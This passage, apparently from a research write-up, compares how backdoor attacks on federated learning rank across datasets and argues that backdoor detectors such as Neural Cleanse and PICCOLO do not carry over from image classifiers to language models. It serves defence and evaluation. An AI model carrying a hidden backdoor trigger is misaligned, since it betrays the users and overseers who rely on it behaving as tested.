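The order of the attacks stayed similar on the other image dataset but changed much more on the remaining datasets. With only nine attacks, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance, and the datasets differ in their numbers of classes and parties. Even so, a company that tested LFBA only on CIFAR-10 would probably dismiss an attack that succeeds more than 95% of the time on Vehicle.

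A result on small image classifiers can show that a kind of attack is possible and suggest how a defence might work. PICCOLO, for example, grew out of the same idea as Neural Cleanse. But the detection rate, the cut-off and the ranking of methods do not carry over to other systems, and some of the original measurements cannot be made on a model that writes text.

A user who plans to adapt a downloaded language model should look for tests on the same base model, with triggers and behaviours like those they are worried about. The tests should also include clean models adapted in the same way, because a detector may flag the effects of ordinary fine-tuning as a backdoor.
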